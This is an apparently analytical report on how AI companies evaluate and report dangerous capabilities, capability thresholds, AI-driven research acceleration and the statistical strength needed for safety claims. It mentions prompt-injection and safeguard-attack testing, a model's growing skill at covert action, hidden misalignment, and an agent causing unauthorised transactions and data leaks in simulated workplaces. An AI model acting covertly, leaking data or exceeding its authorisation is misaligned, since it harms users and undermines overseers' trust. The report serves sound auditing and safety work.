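Reporting the results for every reasonable choice avoids much of this. When Anthropic measured in April whether its models' progress had sped up, it split the history at three dates and reported the whole range of results. Recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on the date. If the company had published only the lowest figure, readers would not have known that another date gave a figure more than twice as high.

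### Retired tests and broken series

Anthropic's April report and Anthropic's September report give reasons for most of the changes to their tests:

| Test | Change | Stated reason | What readers can still compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests saturated by Claude Opus 4.5 | Dropped by April | Saturation | Only older models |
| Short computational biology tasks | Dropped by April | Concerns about the tasks and scoring | Little, since the older scores are also in doubt |
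| AI research tasks | Partly reported in April, not run in September | Recent models beat the best human results on many of them | Models up to Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym (finding known software flaws) | Dropped by September | Saturation | Models up to its removal |
| Automated attacks on hacking safeguards | Two tasks removed, seven added | The two broke under tighter security | Four models, all rerun on the new version |
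| CoBench (diagnosing real engineering problems) | More problems added | None given beside the scores | Only models run on the same version |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Some older models left out | Attackers had tailored attacks to those models | Models the attackers had not targeted |

Most of these reasons are sound. For example, it is sensible to leave out the models that attackers had targeted, because attacks chosen for beating particular models will make those models look unusually weak. The case for dropping CyberGym is harder to judge from these two reports. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on it in April, so either later models scored much closer to 1 or many of the remaining tasks were unsolvable.

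Removing tests from a report can mislead readers even when each removal is justified. If a company retires each test of a dangerous ability once a model passes it and replaces it with a harder one, every report will include tests that the model fails. A reader who counted the failures might think that each new model was about as limited as the last. The retired tests should stay in the report as a list of what models can already do. Anthropic did part of this in April, when it reported that Mythos Preview exceeded the best human results on the research tasks and that the tasks no longer provided evidence of a gap.

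When tests are saturated, the claim that a model is below a capability threshold can have little formal support. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic is probably right that Mythos 5.1 can't automate AI research, but complains that the evaluations for this threshold and for new biological and chemical weapons have become "largely vibe checks". Expert judgement may well be more informative than a test that every model passes, but a company's staff can unintentionally become more lenient from one model to the next, which can't happen with a fixed answer key.

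When a series breaks, readers also can't see gradual change. On one version of CoBench, Claude Mythos 5 scored somewhat worse than Mythos Preview. On a later version, Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5. These two comparisons don't show whether Mythos 5.1 is better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic could answer this by running Mythos Preview on the later version, as it did with older models in its test of hacking safeguards.

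Reruns can also reveal old mistakes. Anthropic found that it had marked some successful answers as failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so earlier reports may have understated its models' ability. It also found that some research tasks had limited Claude Opus 4.6 to a fifth of the text the model could handle at once, and it reran them. The corrections did not change its earlier decisions. If Anthropic had replaced the tests instead of rerunning them, it might not have found either error.

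### What outsiders found missing

STREAM is a checklist of details that a report should give about tests for chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria cover each test's relevance, construction, setup, results, comparison with people and interpretation. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually judged each test independently. All three authors then settled disagreements and invited comments from the companies.

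At least one report wholly or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that the comparison counted, but no report came close to meeting them all:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory skills (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-related knowledge (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

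The three companies left out different things. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test, but it left out the human scores that the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added human scores for all six of Google DeepMind's tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Without those scores, readers could see only that it was better than earlier Gemini models.

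None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most notable gaps were sample questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. The last matters most for selection, because a company that says beforehand which results would lead to a higher risk rating can't easily explain them away afterwards. Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results, which the company can later revise with reasons, rather than a binding rule.

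Some of the authors had also helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might judge some criteria differently. The checklist measures disclosure, so a company could meet every criterion and still reach the wrong conclusion. The three reports also predate STREAM, and reporting has improved in some ways. In September 2026, Anthropic gave the number of attempts, the time limit and the token limit for its biological prediction task. It also wrote that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85% on CoBench. A lower score is therefore evidence against that ability, but this threshold leaves open which results would make Anthropic conclude that the model had it.

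*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey of public test results of all kinds, combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the entries. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Among 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported, 52% contained results that differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold.

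Some of these figures partly reflect gaps in the database. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 recommended documentation fields (10.7%), but the researchers had matched documentation records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The low median may therefore reflect how much the system failed to collect as well as how little the benchmarks' authors published. The settings may also have been in a document that the system did not read. Reuel and colleagues argue that any platform using the same sources would find the same patterns, but that doesn't rule out incomplete collection as an explanation.

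The disagreements between organisations are more worrying. The threshold for counting a disagreement ignores sampling error, so some of the differences are due to chance. With a true score of 80% and ρ = 0.5, two runs of the same 100 questions would differ by more than 5 points about one time in six. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain differences in half of the groups, unless most of the tests were very small. When only one organisation has reported a result, readers cannot tell whether another would have got a different one.

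Longer reports aren't necessarily easier to compare. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 reports totalling about 476,000 words. They found that companies often run different tests, or use different versions and settings of the same test, so two long reports may have few results that readers can compare directly. A short table of tests that every company ran in the same way would help readers more than longer reports would.

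### Missing and late reports

A company can also release a model without any report. When critics objected that Google had done this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company replied that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card in April 2025, and the version that Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June, about three months after the release. Because the public could already use the model, the label "experimental" did little to reduce the risk or the need for evidence. Google's distinction would have been reasonable if only a few testers had had access.

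Other companies have published much less than Google. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6, which Free Systems dates to August 2026, was the first of xAI's Grok models to come with extensive documentation. This also limits surveys of published reports. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that published enough to compare, so their results probably make the industry as a whole look more open than it was.

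### Reasons for withholding details

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. A sample question about biological weapons could help an attacker, and publishing a whole test would contaminate it. A detailed account of how a company got past its model's refusals might help others do the same. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with sensitive details, such as the name of the pathogen, removed. They also suggest giving details that must stay secret to an outside reviewer, who can publicly confirm that the company followed good practice. STREAM accepts such a confirmation in place of the details.

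Security is a much weaker reason for leaving out statistics. The number of questions, the number of runs, the snapshot tested and the confidence interval would be of almost no use to an attacker. An auditor should therefore expect a report to include them even for the most sensitive tests.

Claims are hardest to audit when the secret information is itself the evidence. In April, Anthropic said that its models were improving faster than before because of human research, not help from AI, and that interviews with the people involved supported this. It called these interviews its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the research was sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail.

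By September, less of the evidence about automated research was public. Anthropic redacted many of its measures of how much AI was speeding up its work. In April, it had published three examples of Mythos Preview making mistakes that a good researcher would not, but for Mythos 5.1 it described such mistakes only in general terms. These omissions made it even harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgement that the model couldn't replace its researchers, which was based mainly on its staff's experience.

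METR's access partly filled this gap. Besides the 212 scores, it received answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff, ran a few of its own tests and used another source it could not disclose. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This is useful support because METR saw results that the public could not. But METR said it had not tried to verify whether the model was below any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

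## How a threshold verdict is reached

A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that a company's policy describes in words, and no test measures it directly. Staff therefore pick a test to stand in for that ability (a proxy) and choose a score that would cause concern (a cut-off). They then weigh the scores and other evidence to reach a verdict. The table shows these steps for Claude Mythos 5.1 and known biological weapons, using one of the tests Anthropic ran.

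| Step | For Mythos 5.1 | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a known weapon | Below this level, the model needs no special protections |
| Proxy | Virology Capabilities Test | Models that troubleshoot laboratory protocols well on paper can help someone in a laboratory |
| Cut-off | 0.221, the experts' average | A model at this score knows about as much as an adviser worth worrying about |
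| Verdict | The model "may cross" the threshold, so Anthropic treats it as if it does | The other tests and the experts' ratings don't outweigh this one |

Each assumption can fail while the others hold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so the cut-off is hardly in dispute, but people might dispute whether the test is a good proxy for the capability of concern. In the Active Site trial, models with strong scores on biology questions did not clearly help novices finish laboratory work.

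### Why an easy test can only rule an ability out

Anthropic used to test its models on a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research. Passing didn't show that a model could do so, because it might still lack other necessary skills.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass an easy test 98% of the time, and one without it would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%. If models improve until even those without the ability pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to 20.5%, so the test is almost useless for any model that passes it.

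This way of ruling out an ability works only if the skill is necessary and the testers brought out the model's best performance. The first condition limits how high a cut-off can be. To pass the higher of two cut-offs on one of Anthropic's biological design tasks, a model must average a higher score than the best of 57 human participants. A model could be useful to a weapons team without beating all 57, so falling short of that cut-off rules out very little.

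### Stein-Perlman's critique

The best-known criticism of these verdicts is Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). He first notes that many of the results look strong. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and the company called the fourth nearly saturated. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Yet OpenAI concluded that neither model had crossed the relevant threshold.

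He then argues that the companies did not explain how they got from the results to the verdicts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological weapons, but did not say what score would show that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic did publish cut-offs, but mostly without saying what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. It also repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. Since Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, that comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

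Some of the evidence also came from very small samples. Anthropic named certain network hacking challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk, and Opus 4 solved two of the four that Anthropic reported. The exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 7% to 93%.

He also complains that poor elicitation made the scores too low. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had earlier scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then allowed several attempts and got about 0.72. If 0.15 were a simple success rate, eight independent attempts would be enough to explain the increase. After Meta ruled out dangerous hacking ability in a model, other researchers raised its score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%.

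These examples support his conclusion, but that conclusion doesn't imply that the verdicts are false. Stein-Perlman writes that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, and that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety. He also calls his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, because the public information didn't allow a systematic study.

A company could reply that these tests are short and self-contained, while building a weapon takes months of work and requires remembering what went wrong. That is a fair reason to doubt that a high score shows a model is dangerous. But a company that relies on this argument can no longer use the test to rule out danger, and needs to say what other evidence shows that the model falls short on longer work.

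The companies have since answered part of the critique by dropping the claims he attacked. They now assume their strongest models may be able to help with known biological weapons. Anthropic has also become clearer about what its tests can show. It calls its automated tests for new biological weapons "necessary but not sufficient" for a verdict, and it acknowledged when its research tasks stopped being informative. His main request, that companies say which results would change their minds, remains largely unmet for the thresholds they still claim to be below.

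### How the second biological threshold changed

Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers new weapons. Its wording changed between the safety reports for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September:

| | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
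| How much help | "Significantly help" | Take the place of one of a few world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |
| How much harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Catastrophic |

In April, Anthropic acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" of the threshold's old wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, because they made people more productive in general. It said this reading missed the risk it had in mind, a major change in what attackers could do, like having constant access to a world-leading expert. It also said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among its policy changes.

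An auditor has some reason to accept the revision. Anthropic announced the problem before fixing it, and the old wording was bad because a search engine might cross the threshold if any gain in productivity counts as significant help. Anthropic was also already testing for something close to the new standard in April, when its experts rated the model on a scale that ended at "world-leading expert". Some of the changes also made the threshold easier to cross. The new version covers weapons that would do less damage than the old one required, and it refers to well-resourced teams, which need less help from the model than the moderately resourced teams in the old version.

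Still, the change in how much help counts is the one that decides the verdict, and it made the threshold much harder to cross when models had arguably already crossed it. If a company can raise a threshold whenever a model reaches it, the threshold doesn't constrain the company. The auditor should record that the April threshold, as written, had been met. After any change, the auditor should also ask for verdicts on at least one model under both the old and new wordings, so readers can tell whether a "below the threshold" verdict depends on the new definition.

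The September wording also poses a problem, because few tests can show that a model falls short of it. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower cut-off on the biological design task and the only cut-off on a second task, predicting which modified viral shells would assemble. Anthropic therefore based its verdict on weaknesses experts had noticed. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it accepted weak plans instead of challenging them. It sometimes misrepresented findings in the literature, and it gave overconfident estimates.

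This argument also relies on prerequisites, since Anthropic treats each weakness as disqualifying. That is plausible for the lack of original ideas but less clear for the other weaknesses, because a team of trained biologists could check the literature themselves. Anthropic reports that better prompts and tools partly fixed these other weaknesses, but not the shortage of ideas. It also suspects that they were worse in the helpful-only version the experts used than in the released model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. An auditor should therefore ask how the verdict would change if the lack of original ideas were the only weakness left.

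### The tests that models outgrew

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be crossed in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which in September meant within a factor of five. Or AI could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

The cut-offs for the research tasks were set in hours of skilled human work. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model. A fourfold speed-up counted as four to eight hours of work, and Mythos Preview achieved almost 52-fold. It missed one published cut-off, passing 77% of the complex tests for a new compiler when 90% would have counted as 40 hours. Anthropic still said that the suite no longer provided evidence against the dangerous ability, which was more cautious than claiming that this miss ruled the ability out.

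Outside testers also ran out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR relied on trends and some information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

To judge whether a model could replace researchers, Anthropic came to rely on its own staff's experience. In April it called its verdict a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer and said the basis was hard to show to outsiders. The survey of 18 staff members supports that judgement only weakly. Only one of them thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, but if the 18 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all staff who thought so would run from 0.1% to 27%.

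The number of people surveyed may matter less than what they were asked. If the model can't replace an entry-level researcher, it can't replace everyone, so a well-founded "no" would have been enough to rule out the first part of the threshold. But the survey recorded opinions about whether the model could do this, and colleagues who discuss the model every day are likely to make the same mistakes, which adding respondents wouldn't fix. A better test would give the model and some new employees the same assignments for several weeks and have senior staff grade the results without knowing who did the work.

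METR (2026) raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also noted that AI might greatly speed up research before it could replace all the researchers. Anthropic replied in April that, because so much talent and computing power was already going into better models, it expected a dramatic acceleration to require either very broad abilities or narrow ones so powerful that staff would notice them.

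Productivity surveys tend to err in the safer direction, by overstating how much AI speeds up work. In one case that METR (2026) describes, people overestimated, by an average of 40 percentage points, how much AI shortened their tasks. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, a survey that finds little acceleration is stronger evidence than it looks. But they may not err in the same direction when they judge whether a model could replace a colleague.

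### What the capability index can show

For the second part of the threshold, Anthropic relies on its capability index, a combined benchmark score. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, but the threshold is about the rate of improvement, so Anthropic has to compare how fast the index is rising now with how fast it rose before.

One model's score isn't enough to establish whether the pace of progress has doubled. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year, and a year after a possible change of pace, a new model scores 20 points above the old level, an apparent doubling. If the new score is as uncertain as Mythos 5.1's (about 4 points down and 7 points up), the true pace could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7 times the old one, even if the old level and pace are known exactly.

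The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was above the historical trend but on roughly the same trend as its models since Mythos Preview, and that this did not suggest "further acceleration". That may be true, but the policy compares the current pace of progress with the pace before AI contributed much. If the pace had doubled in April and stayed there, every later model would be on the new trend and show no further acceleration.

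Anthropic explained in April why overall progress is a useful place to start. If progress hasn't sped up, AI probably isn't speeding it up. This inference can fail if something else is slowing progress, such as good ideas becoming harder to find, because AI could then be helping a lot while the overall pace stays the same. But progress had already sped up by April, so the verdict on Mythos Preview depended on Anthropic's claim that human research was the cause. Anthropic gave little public support for that claim.

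### METR's estimate of 1.9

On 5 November 2026, METR published a much more detailed study of the same question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

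The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Under other reasonable analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, either because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

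METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The public can't check much of this reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

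Whether 1.9 meets the threshold depends partly on which version of the threshold is used. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy that took effect in July. Under that policy, the pace that the company observes or expects must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic's September verdict used a stricter phrase, that there was no "sustained, AI-attributable 2×" acceleration. On that reading, AI's contribution alone must double the pace. If AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72 times the old one, and the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one to meet the threshold.

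| Standard | What counts | Figure to compare with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| July policy, as Cotra summarises it | Overall pace, observed or expected, with AI as a plausible cause | 1.9 or more |
| September verdict, read strictly | Only the part that AI causes | About 1.7 |

METR's estimate is close to the quantity in the July policy but differs from it in other ways too. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns progress in general. METR's baseline is an average over 19 months, which may be lower than the fastest sustained rate in that period and would make the ratio too high. But AI may already have been helping by 2025, which would make the ratio too low.

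Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The numbers alone don't establish this, since the interval extends well below 2. But they are a much bigger problem for a claim that rules out crossing the threshold, which needs evidence that the ratio is below 2. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution for the ratio, there is roughly a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with the same verdict as before. Mowshowitz then objected to the verdict on this threshold but accepted the one on new biological weapons.

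METR's review of Mythos 5.2 doesn't resolve the disagreement. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but that judgment concerns the first part of the threshold. METR also wrote the review in September, before finishing its larger assessment, and refers readers to that assessment for the broader picture.

Anthropic seems to have been less sure in private than its public verdict suggested. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. "Not yet by a factor of 2"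 correctly summarizes a best estimate of 1.97, but it omits how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was, which readers need to know to judge how secure the conclusion is. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Some much larger numbers in this debate measure something else. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models then imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output.

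Neither figure means that progress has more than doubled. Cotra explains the difference with a simple model in which progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better algorithms. To double the overall pace through algorithms alone, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. But finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

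The same model, run in the other direction, implies that doubling researchers' output makes algorithms improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Cotra's figures imply that algorithms contribute between half and two-thirds of progress, so the overall pace rises by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. Kwa's lower bound is therefore compatible with Anthropic being far below its threshold. Cotra estimates that maintaining a doubled pace now takes about a tenfold increase in labour, because the easy ideas run out sooner. That is close to what the staff report, though METR's work on surveys is a reason not to give the match much weight.

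An auditor should check the units of any claim about acceleration, because a company could truthfully describe the same situation as a small speed-up in progress or a large one in research labour.

### Precaution and early warning

OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement, while Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed its threshold for AI research. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's High threshold is lower. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High at roughly the level where every researcher has an assistant as good as a strong mid-career research engineer, which is much less than replacing all the researchers or doubling the pace of progress. OpenAI's next level, Critical, is far beyond both, with progress at five times its 2024 speed as one of the signs. Google DeepMind, which also uses a different threshold,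 found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" for Gemini 4 Argon. That finding is hard to place on either company's scale without knowing what Google DeepMind would count as significant.

When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can assume as a precaution that it has, as all three companies have done for known biological weapons. For new biological weapons, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold, but it restricts the model's help with sensitive biological research more than it does for weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. An auditor should ask what else the company would do if it declared the threshold crossed. The verdict hardly matters if the company would do nothing more, but otherwise the company is relying on the verdict to justify leaving out the extra protections.

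Precaution is harder to apply to AI research, because the main users are the company's own staff. A classifier that blocked dangerous requests would have to block their work.

Google DeepMind's framework provides for early-warning alerts, which should go off before a model reaches the threshold so that the company has time to prepare. The gap between the alert and the threshold has to cover both the progress models make between tests and the error in the tests. If a score rises by 2 points a month, the company tests every three months, and the margin of error is 4 points, the alert should be at least 10 points below the threshold. If the score rises twice as fast, the alert should be at least 16 points below.

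Anthropic designed its threshold for AI research as an early warning too. It is supposed to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. This is why METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), could agree that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low and still find it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Crossing it would not have meant that disaster was close. A company also gains little by arguing over whether development is 1.9 or 2.0 times as fast as before, because waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

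### Why Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk

In August 2026, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The labels were already easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic had to correct its safety report for Mythos 5 because the summary gave the risk as "low" and the detailed section gave it as "very low".

Anthropic raised the rating in August mainly because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain about the risk. When most of the danger comes from an unlikely bad case, greater uncertainty also raises the estimated risk. Suppose a company is 95% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is really 1 in 100. Its overall estimate is about 1 in 1,700. If some incidents raise the 5% to 15%, the estimate nearly triples to about 1 in 630, even though the most likely value is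 still 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic's August report reaches its verdict on alignment from eight claims, not from a single test or cut-off. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The incidents are most relevant to the claim about known misalignment and a similar one about models that misbehave only in certain situations. Mythos 5.1 then weakened the claim about covert action because it was somewhat better at acting covertly than earlier models, but Anthropic decided that this did not change the overall rating. Without knowing how much each claim contributes, an auditor can't tell how much further one of them could weaken before the rating would have to change.

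Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons in the same report, for a more concrete reason. It had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). So for part of the time that Anthropic rated this risk "very low", one of the safeguards behind the rating was not working as the company believed. The models' scores on biology tests could not have revealed this, because the fault was in the safeguards.

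## How strong the evidence for safety should be

When OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra's drop in the hate category not statistically significant and didn't pursue it further, it left the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model got worse. If OpenAI had to show that any decline was smaller than a stated margin, the same data might not be enough. That requirement would also give companies a reason to run larger tests, whereas a company that only has to avoid finding a significant decline is better off with a small one.

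### The cost-of-error rule

Where the burden should fall depends on what each mistake costs. Kaur derives a rule for this from decision theory. Suppose a model's failure rate is either acceptable or unacceptable. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when:

P(unacceptable) × cost of false assurance ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of needless delay

Let L be the harm from false assurance divided by the harm from needless delay. The company should release the model only if the odds that it is unacceptable are at most 1/L. If those odds were O before testing, the test results must be at least L × O times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is not.

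The same rule determines who has the burden of proof. If false assurance is 100 times as bad as delay (L = 100), a company can release an untested model only when the chance that it is unacceptable is at most 1 in 101. If the chance is higher, the company has to produce evidence. For a harmless but embarrassing fault, L might be 1, and the company could release the model unless the fault was more likely than not.

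With even odds and L = 100, the evidence must favour the acceptable rate by 100 to 1. According to Kaur's sample sizes, reaching that ratio takes 915 independent trials with no failures when the failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, and about 92,000 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

A company would be unwise to plan on seeing no failures, though, because a model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would get through 915 trials without one only about 1% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures: 15 or fewer in 3,000 trials also favour the lower rate by at least 100 to 1, and the acceptable model would achieve that 57% of the time. With 6,000 trials and up to 36 failures allowed, it would pass 88% of the time. So 915 trials is the smallest test that could provide evidence this strong, but most acceptable models would need a much larger one.

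### Who sets the inputs

This table shows how many clean trials the rule requires for different inputs, when the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Chance before testing that the rate is unacceptable | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 10% | 21 | 478 | 936 |
| 1% | None | 2 | 460 |

Even large disagreements about how bad a disaster would be have only a modest effect on the size of the test. If we start from even odds, raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of trials by only half. The tolerable failure rate matters much more, because making it ten times lower makes the test about ten times larger.

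A low enough starting probability of a fault can remove the need for evidence, so an auditor should ask where that probability came from. A company's record will rarely justify a starting probability as low as 1%. Even if its last ten models all lacked the fault, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models with the fault is 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 models, all without the fault.

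Companies set many of these inputs themselves, including the capability thresholds in policies such as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). But a company doesn't bear all the harm from its mistakes. Suppose false assurance would do 100 units of harm, 10 of them to the company, and the company would lose 1 unit from delay. L is then 100 for society but 10 for the company. Starting from even odds, the company would stop testing after 458 trials instead of 915. Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the model, and counting that harm would lower L for society.

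*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI in high-stakes work such as criminal justice, lets the team that deploys a system choose its release thresholds but requires it to record each choice and the reasons for it. An auditor could require the same of an AI company, then recalculate the verdict with other plausible inputs. People don't need to agree on the exact numbers if the verdict stays the same.

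The rule leaves out some of a company's options. For example, a company can release a model to a few partners first, which reduces the harm a mistake would do and so can justify accepting weaker evidence for that stage.

### The minimum evidence for each claim

The table lists what an auditor should demand for each of the four kinds of claim.

| Evidence | The model lacks a dangerous ability | The model rarely misbehaves | The new model is no worse | The safeguards are sufficient |
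|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Tests, cut-offs and the reason for each cut-off | Which behaviours count, and the highest tolerable rate | The earlier model, and the largest acceptable decline | Attackers' skill, time and access, and the highest tolerable success rate |
| Exact counts | Items, runs and participants, for every snapshot | Failures, items and runs per item | Both models' results on each item | Campaigns, attempts in each, and successes |
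| Suitable interval | Upper limit on the score, allowing for related runs | Upper limit on the failure rate, allowing for related runs | Interval for the paired difference | Upper limit on success per campaign, with all layers active |
| Positive control | A model or specialists known to have the ability | A model known to misbehave in this way | A version made slightly worse on purpose | A system with a known weakness |
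| Tested elicitation | Helpful-only version, with scores at several computing budgets | Several prompts and tools, and a check for test recognition | The same setups for both models | Independent attackers who adapt to the safeguards |
| Checked grader | Agreement with experts | Sensitivity and specificity against human labels | Error rates on each model | Human review of attacks that the grader counted as failures |
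| Result that would have reversed the conclusion | A score that means the threshold may be crossed | A number of failures that stops the release | A decline that stops the release | A kind of successful attack that stops the release |

Fixing the criteria beforehand includes deciding which results must pass separately. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra as an agent in simulated workplaces, with its default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The model caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 3.0% of cases overall, but the rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and 4.5% for leaking data. The model would have passed a 4% limit on the overall rate despite those two results. Komarla and Szymanski avoid this by allowing a minimum score for every measure as well as for the average.

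An auditor can reach one of three findings. A claim is *supported* if the evidence meets the required strength for the claim as the company worded it. It is *supported within stated limits* if the evidence is strong enough only for a narrower claim, which the auditor should write out. Otherwise the finding is *not shown*, which doesn't mean the claim is false.

Some empty rows matter more than others, so the auditor shouldn't simply count the rows a company has filled. A missing positive control can invalidate a null result, but a missing grader check matters less when one model fails ten times as often as another, since only a very bad grader could produce that gap.

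Companies sometimes make the narrower claim themselves. OpenAI planted off-limits targets beside very hard hacking problems, and GPT-6 Astra never attacked them. But OpenAI points out that the test covered only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

### Auditing a claim about hostile instructions

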